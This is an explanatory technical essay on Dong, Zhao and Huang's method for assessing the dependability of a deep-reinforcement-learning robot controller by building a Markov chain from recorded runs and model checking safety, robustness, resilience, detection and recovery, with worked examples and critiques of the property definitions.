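# Dependability of robots controlled by deep reinforcement learning: the probabilistic model checking method of Dong, Zhao and Huang

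## What the method is for and what it is built from

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error, using rewards. The trained network often serves as a robot's controller, turning sensor readings into motor commands by a rule that no engineer has written down. Engineers use dependability as an umbrella term for a system's reliability, safety, availability and performance. Counting how often a small wheeled robot crashes in a room full of obstacles measures only part of its dependability, because a robot that never crashes can still do badly on some of these properties.

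Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to measure more than whether a robot crashes. In one of their examples, a robot that drives in circles forever is safe, but nobody would accept it. In another, two robots both get out of danger, and the quicker one is better even though a count of crashes would rate them equal. To measure such differences, they record many runs, each a single mission from start to end, and reduce every moment of a run to one of a few risk levels. They then estimate a small probabilistic model from the counts and use a program to compute safety, resilience, robustness, detection and recovery from that model.

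Yi Dong, Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang worked in the computer science department of the University of Liverpool when they posted the preprint in September 2021. They then took the paper to IROS, a large robotics conference, which opened in Kyoto on 24 October 2022. An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018), dates from Zhao's time at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. It applied the same kind of analysis to unmanned underwater vehicles, with new estimators for the failure rates. A separate planner supplied the robot's policy in that work, whereas the Liverpool paper analyses policies learned by a neural network.

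### From a learned policy to a Markov chain

The Markov decision process is the usual model of a machine acting in an uncertain world. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. For the robot, a state is what its laser scanner reads at one moment, and an action is a pair of speeds. The model uses probabilities because wheels slip and people walk past, so the same command from the same spot does not always have the same result.

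A policy is the trained controller, a function π from states to actions. For example, it might map the state "wall half a metre ahead" to the action "slow down and turn left".

Dong and colleagues trained their policy with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG). *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG for actions that vary continuously. The earlier Deep Q Network, known for learning Atari games, picks the best action from a finite list. This is practical for a joystick, but a robot arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and finer control adds more. DDPG instead trains two networks. The actor maps each state to a single action, and the critic estimates Q(s, a), the average discounted reward the robot receives if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

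During training the robot executes the actor's output plus random noise, so that it also tries actions the actor would not have produced. The algorithm stores each state, action, reward and next state in a memory and repeatedly draws batches of past steps from it. For every step in a batch, it moves the critic's estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. It then shifts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Slowly changing copies of both networks supply the estimates for the next state, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning went very poorly in many environments without them. After training, the robot runs without the noise and its controller is deterministic, so the same readings always produce the same pair of speeds.

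With the policy fixed, the decision process has no decisions left in it. Each state leads to one action, and only the outcome is uncertain. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend on the present state and on nothing earlier. Formally it consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a matrix of transition probabilities whose rows each sum to 1, and labels that mark what is true in each state, such as "crash" or "terminated". Zhao and colleagues write the probability of moving from state i to state j as

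p(i, j) = Σₐ π(a | i) · Pr(j | i, a),

a sum over actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. For a deterministic policy the sum has a single term. Say the policy always turns left in a certain corner, and turning left there leads to open floor nine times in ten and closer to the wall otherwise. The chain's row for that corner then holds 0.9 and 0.1.

Nobody can write down this chain for a laser-guided robot. The distances vary continuously, so there are far too many states, and the probabilities are unknown. Dong and colleagues therefore use recorded runs to estimate a much smaller chain whose states are risk levels instead of sensor readings.

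A Markov chain can also carry rewards, which are non-negative numbers that the analyst attaches to states or transitions and adds up along a path. Unlike the reward signal that shapes the network in training, they have no influence on the robot. If every transition has a reward of 1, the total is the length of the mission in steps. If each state has a reward that is higher the closer the robot is to obstacles, the total measures how much danger the robot went through.

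### Properties and model checkers

Dong and colleagues state their properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for claims about how a chain behaves over time. Their method needs only a small part of PCTL. The symbol ◇ means "eventually"; PRISM's manual page *Property specification* uses the letter F instead.

| Notation | Meaning | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| ◇ goal | "goal" holds at some step of the path | it reaches the goal, however late |
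| ◇ (near ∧ ◇ goal) | "near" holds at some step, and "goal" then or later | it comes dangerously close to an obstacle and still reaches the goal |
| P=? [ ◇ goal ] | the probability of such a path | its chance of ever reaching the goal |
| R=? [ ◇ goal ] | the expected reward collected before "goal" first holds | with 1 on every transition, the average number of steps to the goal |

PCTL can also express yes-or-no properties, such as whether the probability of reaching the goal is at least 0.99. Dong and colleagues prefer to calculate the probability itself, because it shows by how much a robot passes and provides a baseline for later versions of the policy to improve on.

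A model checker is the program that calculates these values. In an invented chain with three states, a moving robot keeps moving with probability 0.90 at each step, reaches the goal with probability 0.08 and crashes with probability 0.02. Goal and crash are both final. Let x be the chance that a moving robot eventually reaches the goal. It can reach the goal at this step, or keep moving and have the same chance again, so x = 0.08 + 0.90x, which gives x = 0.8. Similarly, the expected number of steps until the mission ends is e = 1 + 0.90e, which gives e = 10. For larger models, the program first simplifies the model, then sets up an equation for each state and solves the equations together, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*.

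PRISM's *Reward-based properties* defines the expected reward up to a target, queried with R=?, as infinite if there is any chance that a path misses the target. In the example, one mission in five crashes, so the expected number of steps to the goal is infinite, even though the missions that succeed take ten steps on average.

PRISM and Storm are two widely used model checkers. Dong and colleagues wrote their chain in PRISM's modelling language, which Storm also supports. The user supplies a model and a list of properties, and the tool returns yes, no or a number for each property. A simulation would estimate the same number from a sample of paths. The model checker accounts for every path the model allows, so it adds no sampling error, only a small numerical error.

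However, that precision applies to the model, and any error in the chain carries over into the result. Zhao and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that verification assumes the formal model accurately reflects the real system, which is harder to justify for an autonomous robot in a changing environment than for conventional machinery.

### Why not verify the network itself

Dong and colleagues use recorded runs rather than trying to prove properties of the network directly from its weights, which are available, because such a proof would take a lot of computation and there is no model of the environment.

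To show how much computation verification can take, they cite *Reluplex* by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), which showed that verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete. In practice, the running time of known exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The difficulty comes from units called ReLUs, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A proof that treats these two cases separately may have to check up to 2ⁿ combinations for n units. The Reluplex algorithm avoids splitting many of the units into cases. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of a family of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, including that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

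Dong and colleagues concluded that direct verification works only for very small models. That judgement is now somewhat out of date. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) gave the competing tools about two minutes per property on those same aircraft networks, where the original proofs took anything from seconds to days. Another of their benchmarks uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though it tests only whether altering the pixels of a given picture can change the label. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, and the benchmarks closest to a robot use tiny networks. One, on the stability of a flying robot's controller, has 275 parameters. Another covers nine control tasks with networks of roughly 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and states of two to six dimensions.

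The missing model of the environment is the harder obstacle to overcome, because a faster verifier would not supply one for a cluttered laboratory. A proof about the network alone covers only the command it gives for certain readings at a single step. Whether the robot reaches its destination depends on how the room responds over many steps, and no formula describes a room in which people move about. The control benchmarks avoid this problem because their designers could build the dynamics of the controlled system into the network under test. For the flying robot, they used a second small network trained to approximate the dynamics.

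Shielding limits the actions an opaque controller can take. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions of the shield, a program that runs alongside the learner. One gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. The other monitors the action the learner chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Dong and colleagues object that such methods consider only the robot's current state, while whether an action is good depends on what happens afterwards.

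This is a fair description of how a shield intervenes, one step at a time, but less so of how its designers compute it. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance by solving a game against the environment, and it keeps the system out of every state from which the environment could later force a failure. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. Looking ahead like this requires a model of the environment, though a coarse and cautious one is enough.

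The better way to contrast shielding with Dong and colleagues' method is by purpose. A shield changes what the robot does to enforce a rule that something bad never happens, and the robot driving in circles never breaks that rule. Dong and colleagues want to measure how well the missions go, which shielding does not do.

### The robot and its two environments

The test case is a TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi, a compact programmable robot that runs on ROS, a common software platform for robots. Its laser scanner covers 360 degrees and, according to Dong and colleagues, measures distances up to 3.15 metres. The readings at time t form the state, a list of n numbers. The policy uses the state to compute two action variables, a linear velocity (how fast to drive) and an angular velocity (how fast to turn). A Raspberry Pi computer and a control board then drive the two motors accordingly. The task is to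 reach a goal area without hitting anything.

Dong and colleagues trained the policy in Gazebo, a robot simulator, in a maze with obstacles. They used a simulator because the robot has to crash to learn that crashing is bad, which would be too expensive with real hardware. The training reward depended on the distance to obstacles and on how sharply the robot changed its speed, with a large penalty for a crash and a much larger reward for reaching the goal. An attempt ended when the robot crashed, reached the goal, or stayed stuck for more than 1,000 steps.

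The physical environment is a laboratory room in which Dong and colleagues placed fixed and moving objects at random. They represent all the disturbances of a real deployment, such as wind, weather and uneven ground, as random noise on the sensor readings. The spread of that noise, σ, is the disturbance level. They define risk for this robot in terms of its distance to the closest obstacle, which they can calculate from the scanner's readings at every step of a run.

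## Building the Markov chain from recorded runs

### Risk levels

Dong and colleagues set the boundaries between risk levels at whole metres from the nearest obstacle. At 3 metres or more, the risk is negligible (N). From 2 to 3 metres the robot is in B1, the mildest benign failure level, and from 1 to 2 metres it is in B2. Their experiments use three benign levels, so B3 covers the last metre. A collision is a catastrophic failure (C). "Failure" is a loose term here, since a robot in B1 has only come within 3 metres of an obstacle.

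N therefore covers the last 15 centimetres of the scanner's range and everything beyond it. Dong and colleagues also assume that every run starts in N. This assumption fails in a room less than 6 metres wide, where no spot is 3 metres from every wall. A robot there never reaches N unless the analyst moves the boundaries.

Distance is a suitable measure of risk for a wheeled robot whose main danger is hitting things, but other robots need other measures. For the underwater vehicle that Zhao and colleagues analysed in 2018, the unsafe state was low visibility, for example in muddy water. The analyst also chooses how many levels to use. More levels preserve more detail, but they spread the same recordings over more transitions, so each probability is estimated from fewer observations.

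### From counts to probabilities

Once every moment has a level, a run becomes a string such as N, N, B1, B2, B1, N. This one contains five transitions: N to N, N to B1, B1 to B2, B2 to B1 and B1 to N. Dong and colleagues count the transitions in all the runs and divide each count by the number of transitions that leave the same level:

p̂(i, j) = n(i, j) / n(i).

Here n(i, j) is the number of transitions from level i to level j, and n(i) is the total number out of level i.

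This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of probabilities that makes the recorded data most likely. In a Markov chain, the transitions out of level i are like n(i) rolls of one loaded die, so the analyst can estimate each row of the matrix separately. The counts in a row then follow a multinomial distribution. Apart from a constant factor, their probability is the product of p(i, j) raised to the power n(i, j), over all j. Its logarithm is

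Σⱼ n(i, j) · ln p(i, j),

and the task is to make this as large as possible while the row still sums to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one entry to another must bring no gain, so n(i, j) / p(i, j) has the same value λ for every j that occurs in the data. Hence p(i, j) = n(i, j) / λ, and because the row sums to 1, λ must equal n(i). *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves the corresponding result for a whole chain: apart from states and transitions that are unreachable from the start, the chain built from the counts is the only one that makes the observed trace most likely.

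In an invented example with a single benign level, B, an engineer records 26 runs with 1,300 transitions in total. Six runs end in a crash and 20 end without one.

| From | To N | To B | To C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 900 (0.90) | 100 (0.10) | 0 (0) | 1,000 |
| B | 84 (0.28) | 210 (0.70) | 6 (0.02) | 300 |

The numbers in brackets are the estimated probabilities. When this robot is far from obstacles, it comes close to one about once in ten steps. When it is close, at each step it stays close with probability 0.70 and crashes with probability 0.02.

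These probabilities depend on the length of a step. If the engineer recorded the scanner's readings twice as often, the robot would have less time to change level between two readings, and the probabilities of staying in N or B would rise. The chain therefore describes the robot at one recording rate, so counts from logs with different rates do not belong in the same table.

### Adding the end of the mission

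If the chain contains only the risk levels, the robot can never complete its mission, because C (crash) is the only final state. From N the robot eventually enters B, where it has a 2% chance of crashing at every step, so in the long run it crashes with probability 1. Real missions are finite, and most of those in the example end successfully.

Dong and colleagues add a second chain with two states, "in progress" and "ended". If l is the mean length of a mission in steps, the mission ends at each step with probability 1/l and continues with probability 1 − 1/l. The probability that it lasts exactly k steps is then (1 − 1/l)ᵏ⁻¹ / l, and the mean length is still l. The model stays small because the chain does not have to count steps, but some of the missions it generates are far shorter or longer than the recorded ones.

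In the example, l = 1,300 / 26 = 50, so the mission ends with probability 0.02 and continues with probability 0.98. Both chains move at every step, and the probability of a joint move is the product of the two separate probabilities. A robot in N whose mission is in progress has these possibilities:

- it stays in N and continues, with probability 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882;
- it moves to B and continues, with probability 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098;
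- the mission ends in N, with probability 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018;
- the mission ends in B, with probability 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002.

From B, the robot returns to N and continues with probability 0.2744, or stays in B and continues with probability 0.686. The mission ends in N with probability 0.0056 and in B with probability 0.014. The robot crashes with the remaining probability of 0.02, and a crash is final whether the mission chain continues or ends.

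Multiplying the probabilities assumes that a mission is equally likely to end at any risk level. It also shortens the average run from 50 steps to about 40.5, because it counts crashes twice. The mean of 50 steps already includes the six crashed runs, and the combined chain ends runs by crashing as well as through the mission chain.

With three benign levels, the combined chain has at most ten states (five risk levels times two mission states), so a model checker can analyse it almost instantly.

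### Crashes that never appear in the data

The zero in the table for the step from N to C is harmless if the recording interval is short, because the robot cannot cover 3 metres between two readings. But if the six crashes had not happened, the step from B to C would also have an estimated probability of zero, and the model checker would calculate a crash probability of exactly 0 for missions of any length.

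The data would not justify that. A robot with a 1% chance of crashing at each step near an obstacle has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 such steps without a crash. The formula does not distinguish between a transition that is physically impossible and one that has not occurred yet.

More testing helps only up to a point. Zhao and colleagues put the crash probabilities of carefully engineered systems between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, far too low to measure with a feasible number of tests. If a robot does crash, its engineers usually change it, which makes the old data obsolete. So an assessor mostly has crash-free data, for which ordinary estimators give very optimistic results.

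Their 2018 paper offers two remedies, both from Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of what the assessor believed beforehand. A simple prior consists of a guess p₀ for the transition probability and a pseudo-count n₀, the number of imaginary observations that the guess is worth. After n real transitions out of a state, m of them of the kind in question, the estimate becomes

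(n₀ · p₀ + m) / (n₀ + n).

If n₀ is close to zero, the estimate is close to the frequency m/n. Otherwise it is positive even when m is zero, as long as p₀ is positive. But it is hard to justify exact values for n₀ and p₀, and the estimate is still a single value with no indication of its error.

For transitions that occur reasonably often, Zhao and colleagues therefore let the assessor give ranges for p₀ and n₀, and they calculate the lowest and highest resulting estimates. In their simulated data, an underwater vehicle searching for a valve panel at one of its two speeds made 1,566 transitions, of which 85 led to the next stage of the mission, a frequency of 0.054. With p₀ between 0.01 and 0.1 and n₀ between 100 and 300, the bounds are 88/1,866 and 115/1,866, or about 0.047 and 0.062. The true value in the simulation was 0.05.

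The gap between the bounds also widens if the observed frequency falls outside the range the assessor expected. Operators can take the wider gap as a warning that, for example, the water is much muddier than on earlier missions.

For crashes, the paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, a method from the assessment of safety-critical software. The assessor commits to a single belief, such as "I am 90% confident that a crash from this state is impossible". Infinitely many priors agree with that statement, and the method picks the one that gives the worst result. Let x be the probability of a crash at each step in the unsafe state and θ the confidence that x = 0. The worst prior puts probability θ on zero and all the rest on a single value q. After n crash-free transitions, the expected value of x is then

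(1 − θ) · q(1 − q)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ].

If q is large, n steps without a crash would be very unlikely, so the data all but rule it out. If q is tiny, it adds little to the expected value. The damage is greatest in between. Dropping the second term of the denominator can only increase the fraction, and q(1 − q)ⁿ is largest at q = 1/(n + 1), so

E(x | data) < (1 − θ)/θ · 1/(n + 1) · (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ.

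For θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.00004.

This estimate depends heavily on the prior confidence θ. Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 with the same 1,000 transitions gives 0.00037, nine times as much. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which uses no prior, would extend to about 0.004, though that is an upper limit and not an expected value. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could support such prior beliefs with evidence that developers followed a strict safety standard, IEC 61508. It is harder to see what would support 90% confidence that a controller trained by trial and error can never crash, and a single recorded crash would refute that belief. The paper gives the formula only for crash-free data, though it notes that the method can be extended to data with a few failures.

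Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since worked out the worst case for any number of observed failures, but for a different quantity, the probability that the software will handle its next m tasks without failing. They stress that "conservative" is relative, because the worst prior for one claim need not be the worst for another. They also warn that small departures from the usual assumption of independent trials can have a large effect, as earlier work found. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an extreme case in which a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as failure-free tests accumulate, if the prior evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated. Steps from the same robot run may well be correlated, since they share the same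 room and obstacles.

### The underwater example

Zhao and colleagues tried both estimators on the underwater vehicle, which has to find a valve panel and turn its valves. Their chain has six states, including low visibility and catastrophic failure. They chose the true probabilities themselves, based on information from PANDORA, a European underwater robotics project, and used PRISM to simulate 49 missions. They also used PRISM to solve the chain with the unknown probabilities left as symbols, which produced a formula for each property of a whole mission. They could then insert the bounds on the transition probabilities into these formulas to get bounds on the properties.

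They calculated that the next mission would succeed with a probability between 0.857 and 0.961 and end in catastrophic failure with a probability between 0.0008 and 0.00155. The conservative estimate for a crash from the low-visibility state was 0.000032, about three times the true value of 0.00001, so it overestimated the risk, as intended. The test was favourable, however, because the simulated missions came from a chain with exactly the structure that the estimators assumed, and a real vehicle's missions may not fit that structure.

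In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023), Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues called the 2018 estimators preliminary. Conservative inference had given only an upper bound, which is enough when assessing a crash but of little use for a desirable event that has not happened yet, such as finishing a difficult one-off task. Their new estimator also gives a lower bound and uses continuous-time rates, which do not depend on the length of a step.

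### Plain frequencies in the Liverpool experiments

Dong and colleagues mention that such estimators can replace the frequencies in their method, but in their experiments they use the plain frequencies and calculate no confidence intervals.

In the invented example, the crash probability of 0.02 comes from six crashes in 300 transitions. A standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 0.009 to 0.043, so the upper end is more than four times the lower one. The model checker receives only the figure 0.02, without this uncertainty.

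Dong and colleagues cite an existing method for carrying this uncertainty through to the results. *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2015) starts from the same kind of transition counts. The method calculates an interval for each unknown probability, then searches for the smallest and largest values of the property that these intervals permit, keeping the probabilities in each row summing to 1. If the intervals for two rows each hold with 97.5% confidence, the resulting interval for the property holds with about 95%. In the paper's experiments, ignoring the uncertainty could lead to wrong decisions about whether a system met its requirements. Applying the method to the Liverpool robot would have required only the transition counts and no new recordings.

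Intervals have since become common in related work. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses them for a perception system's detection rates, because a single estimate is a random value affected by noise in the data. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the classical procedure as collecting samples, calculating bounds and repeating if the bounds are too wide. Ordinary intervals lose their guarantee if the analyst keeps checking them and uses the results to decide when to stop, so the paper uses confidence sequences, which remain valid whenever the sampling stops.

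With a physical robot, each repetition adds hours in the laboratory and perhaps collisions. In their workshop slides, *EnnCore*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2022) list building an accurate chain from fewer samples as an open challenge.

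## Computing the five properties, and what the experiments found

Each state of the combined chain consists of a risk level and a mission status. Dong and colleagues build their five properties from three conditions on these states:

- "done": the mission has ended and the robot has not crashed;
- "critical": the robot is at the highest benign risk level and its mission is in progress;
- "clear": the robot is in N and its mission is in progress.

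The method also uses two rewards. The step reward adds 1 for every transition until the mission ends. The deviation reward adds dᵢ for every step at level Bᵢ, where dᵢ measures how far that level is from negligible risk, and adds nothing in N.

The values below are illustrative, calculated on the invented chain from the 26 runs, and are not results for the Liverpool robot. The chain has only one benign level, so its critical situation is B with the mission in progress, and d is set to 1.

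| Property | Formula | Value on the invented chain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | P [ ◇ done ] | 0.807 |
| Robustness | P [ ◇ (critical ∧ ◇ done) ] / P [ ◇ critical ] | 0.768 |
| Resilience | 1 − R(deviation) [ ◇ done ] / (largest dᵢ × R(step) [ ◇ done ]) | 0.771 |
| Detection | 1 − R(step) [ ◇ critical ] / R(step) [ ◇ done ] | 0.789 |
| Recovery | R(step) [ ◇ (critical ∧ ◇ clear) ] − R(step) [ ◇ critical ] | 3.2 steps |

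### Safety and robustness

Safety is the probability that the mission ends without a crash. Let x be this probability for a robot in N and y the same for a robot in B, both with the mission in progress. At each step the mission either ends safely or continues from N or B, so

x = 0.882x + 0.098y + 0.02
y = 0.2744x + 0.686y + 0.0196.

The last number in each line is the chance that the mission ends safely at this step. The solution is x = 0.807 and y = 0.768. Every run starts in N, so safety is 0.807.

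In the recordings, 20 of the 26 runs (77%) ended without a crash, so the chain overestimates safety. It counts crashes twice, both as crashes and as mission endings, so its missions end too early, leaving less time for a crash. Estimating the chance of ending from only the 20 safe endings (20/1,300 per step instead of 26/1,300) would lower safety to 0.761, much closer to the recorded 77%.

Robustness is the probability that a robot completes its mission given that it enters the critical situation. The formula divides the probability of entering the critical situation and still completing the mission by the probability of entering it. A robot in N reaches B before its mission ends with probability 0.098/0.118 = 0.831. By the Markov property, what happens afterwards does not depend on how the robot reached B, so the probability of doing both is 0.831 × y, and dividing by 0.831 leaves y. Robustness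 is therefore safety calculated from the critical situation instead of from the start, and one run of the model checker computes both.

In this chain the robot cannot crash without first being in the critical situation, which links the two properties:

1 − safety = P [ ◇ critical ] × (1 − robustness).

The same holds with three benign levels as long as the robot always passes through B3 before it hits something. If robustness falls, safety has to fall too, unless the robot gets into trouble less often.

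Dong and colleagues describe robustness as behaviour that small disturbances of the input do not change, but their formula does not compare a disturbed robot with an undisturbed one. The disturbance level affects the result only through the recorded runs, so an engineer has to repeat the whole procedure at several noise levels to see how well the robot resists noise.

### Expected rewards that come out infinite

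The other three properties measure amounts of time or danger. To compute resilience, the method adds up the deviation over a successful mission and compares the total with the worst case, a mission of the same length spent entirely at the highest benign level. A robot that never leaves N has a resilience of 1.

For detection, Dong and colleagues assume that the disturbance is present from the first step. They count the steps until the robot first reaches the critical situation, because they consider a disturbance detectable once it has put the robot in danger. Fewer steps give a higher score. Recovery is the number of steps from the critical situation back to N.

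All of these formulas use the expected reward up to a target, which the paper, like PRISM, defines as infinite if the robot might never reach the target. The invented robot reaches the critical situation with probability 0.83, so the expected number of steps to reach it is infinite. The robot ends its mission safely with probability 0.807, so the expected length of a successful mission is also infinite. The formulas for detection and resilience therefore both divide infinity by infinity.

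Better data would not help with detection. In any chain of this form, the mission can end at the first step, so the robot always has some chance of never entering the critical situation.

PRISM's developers say they chose the infinite value when designing the property language because a path that never reaches its target will often accumulate reward forever, as it does when the reward is time. That reasoning does not apply to this chain, because the step reward stops when the mission ends.

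The natural fix is to average only over the runs that reach the target. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, study such averages, for example how long a program takes to terminate, given that it does terminate. They show that the problem is hard for models in which a controller has choices. It is easy for a Markov chain because, as Joachim Klein explained on PRISM's user forum, one can rescale the probabilities in each state and then calculate the reward in the usual way. An extension of PRISM does this automatically.

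Rescaling multiplies each transition probability by the chance of reaching the target from the new state and divides the result by the chance of reaching it from the old one. For the critical situation, the chance of reaching the target is 0.831 from N and 1 from B. The probability of staying in N remains 0.882, the probability of moving to B rises from 0.098 to 0.098/0.831 = 0.118, and the probability of ending in N or B falls to 0. The expected number of steps is 1/0.118, or about 8.5.

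The same procedure gives a mean length of 40.1 steps for successful missions, of which the robot spends 9.2 in B. Hence

detection = 1 − 8.5/40.1 = 0.789
resilience = 1 − 9.2/40.1 = 0.771.

Another convention assigns a reward of zero to any run that never reaches the target. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) uses it, and *Initial Algebra Correspondence under Reachability Conditions* (2025) lists this "partial" expected reward and the "total" one as the two commonly studied versions. On the invented chain, the zero convention leaves resilience unchanged because it shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Detection changes slightly, to 0.782, and would change more for a robot that rarely gets into the critical situation.

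Dong and colleagues describe resilience as the expected deviation in a successful mission and say that the resilience of a crashed mission has no practical meaning. This description fits an average over successful runs only, but their formulas don't include that condition. The published curves show finite values, and it is unclear from the paper how Dong and colleagues obtained them.

Recovery is missing from those curves. The stated reason is that model checkers such as PRISM and Storm cannot calculate rewards for nested formulas, in which one "eventually" sits inside another. But PRISM could already do this. Its manual page on reward-based properties gives an example for Markov chains with the same form as the recovery formula. Dave Parker, one of PRISM's creators, announced such queries as a new feature of version 4.4, which PRISM's news page dates to July 2017, four years before the preprint.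 The query would still have returned infinity, because the robot may crash or finish before it gets back to N.

Recovery can also be calculated without nesting. If the chain starts in the critical situation, recovery is the expected number of steps to "clear". The invented robot has a 0.874 probability of getting from B back to N before its mission ends, and when it does, it takes 1/0.314 = 3.2 steps on average. Normalising this the same way as detection gives a score of 0.921.

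### The three experiments

Dong and colleagues asked how many runs the method needs, whether training improves the properties, and how noise affects them. They present the results as curves. They describe both a simulated and a physical environment but do not report a comparison of runs in the two.

To find out how many runs are enough, they calculated safety, robustness, resilience and detection from increasingly large samples of up to 500 runs. The values were stable in a typical setting, and repeating the experiment with other policies and noise levels led to the same conclusion, especially with about 300 runs or more. They used 300 runs in the other two experiments. In their workshop slides, they said only that the analysis is "insensitive to the sample size".

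A stable curve does not show how close the estimate is to the true value. If each larger sample contains the smaller ones, the curve has to flatten, because ten more runs on top of 300 cannot change the share of crash-free runs by more than about three percentage points. If 90% of 300 independent runs end without a crash, a standard 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 percentage points either way. That is accurate enough to tell a poor policy from a good one, but not to compare two good ones.

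In the training experiment, Dong and colleagues tracked the same four properties over the first 300 training episodes. At first the curves fluctuated strongly because the network's weights were changing drastically. They then settled gradually, though random exploration kept them moving, and finally converged with only minor oscillation. Training made resilience and detection steadier but did not improve them. In the abstract, Dong and colleagues generalise this to the claim that standard training "cannot improve dependability properties", and conclude that these properties need their own training objectives.

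"Cannot" is too strong a claim to base on 300 episodes with one algorithm and one reward function. The result is still plausible for this robot, because the reward for reaching the goal was so large that a policy may have lost little by passing close to obstacles on the way.

In the noise experiment, Dong and colleagues raised the disturbance level σ from 0.1 to 2.0. Safety and robustness fell, while detection and resilience rose. If σ is in metres, like the scanner's readings, the highest level is extreme, because the typical error would be about two thirds of the scanner's whole range. They intend curves of these properties against noise as a guide to whether a robot can be dependable enough in a given environment.

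### Whether the properties conflict

Dong and colleagues conclude that the properties conflict and may require trade-offs in training. If so, a robot could become safer only by becoming less resilient, which would be important for anyone designing a reward function.

At least part of the conflict comes from the definitions. The detection score is higher when danger comes sooner, and a robot that never got into the critical situation would have no detection score. Suppose the invented robot moves from N to B with probability 0.20 instead of 0.10, and everything else stays the same. It now reaches the critical situation after 4.6 steps on average instead of 8.5. Safety falls from 0.807 to 0.721, and detection rises from 0.789 to 0.871. This robot is worse in practice, and it is no better at noticing disturbances, because nothing in the chain represents noticing.

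Resilience has a different flaw because it leaves out crashed runs. Suppose some of the original robot's close calls become collisions, so that it crashes from B with probability 0.10 instead of 0.02 and stays in B with probability 0.62 instead of 0.70. Safety drops to 0.495, but resilience rises from 0.771 to 0.835. It rises because runs that linger near obstacles now tend to end in a crash, which removes them from the average and leaves the runs that mostly stayed clear.

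The same effect can hide progress during training. Suppose the example is reversed, so that the policy learns to turn collisions into narrow escapes. Its safety improves from 0.495 to 0.807, but its resilience gets worse because the narrow escapes now count toward it. A robot can therefore be getting better at handling danger even when its resilience curve is flat.

Neither change reproduces all four trends of the noise experiment. Resilience and detection both rose with σ in the experiment, but moving to B more often lowers resilience, and crashing more often lowers detection. The chain behind the published curves also has three benign levels, so the scores can move in more ways. The curves alone cannot show how much of the rise comes from the definitions.

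A trade-off in training also implies that changing the policy to improve one property makes another worse. Raising the noise does not test this, because it worsens the robot's circumstances without giving its designers a choice between policies. A better test would compare several policies at the same noise level, using measures that do not improve when the robot fails. For example, dividing the expected number of steps in the critical situation over all runs by the mean run length would include the crashed runs. An engineer would still have to consider this measure together with safety, because a crash also shortens the time in danger.

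### Completing a mission and reaching the goal

The "done" condition requires only that the mission has ended and the robot has not crashed. Dong and colleagues call this a successful completion, but the formula does not include reaching the goal, so a run that ends because the robot is stuck also counts as a success.

The robot that drives in circles therefore scores very well. If it stays in N until a time limit ends the run, its safety and resilience are both 1. Its robustness and detection are undefined, because it never enters the critical situation. Runs that last until the time limit also raise the mean mission length. The formulas for detection and resilience divide by this length, so a policy that sometimes gets stuck in a safe place can improve both scores.

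The remedy is to split "ended" into "reached the goal" and "ended otherwise". The logs already contain this information, since the simulator has to detect the goal to give the reward for reaching it. If 15 of the 20 crash-free runs in the invented example had reached the goal and five had got stuck, the mission chain would divide its endings in the same proportion. The robot would then have a safety score of 0.81 but a probability of reaching the goal of about 0.807 × 0.75 = 0.61.

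## What the abstraction loses, and what other methods keep

Recording whether each run reached the goal would correct the definition of success, but the abstraction would remain a source of error. Each risk level merges a vast number of different situations into one state, and the merged states need not behave like a Markov chain.

### When merged states still form a Markov chain

Merging does no harm under a condition that mathematicians call lumpability. Suppose the full model of robot and room is a Markov chain with transition probabilities P(s, t), and the analyst groups its states into levels. The levels form a Markov chain of their own, wherever the robot starts, if any two states s and s′ in the same level satisfy

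Σ P(s, t) = Σ P(s′, t)

for every level J, where both sums run over all states t in J. In other words, knowing exactly where the robot is within its level must not help anyone to predict which level comes next.

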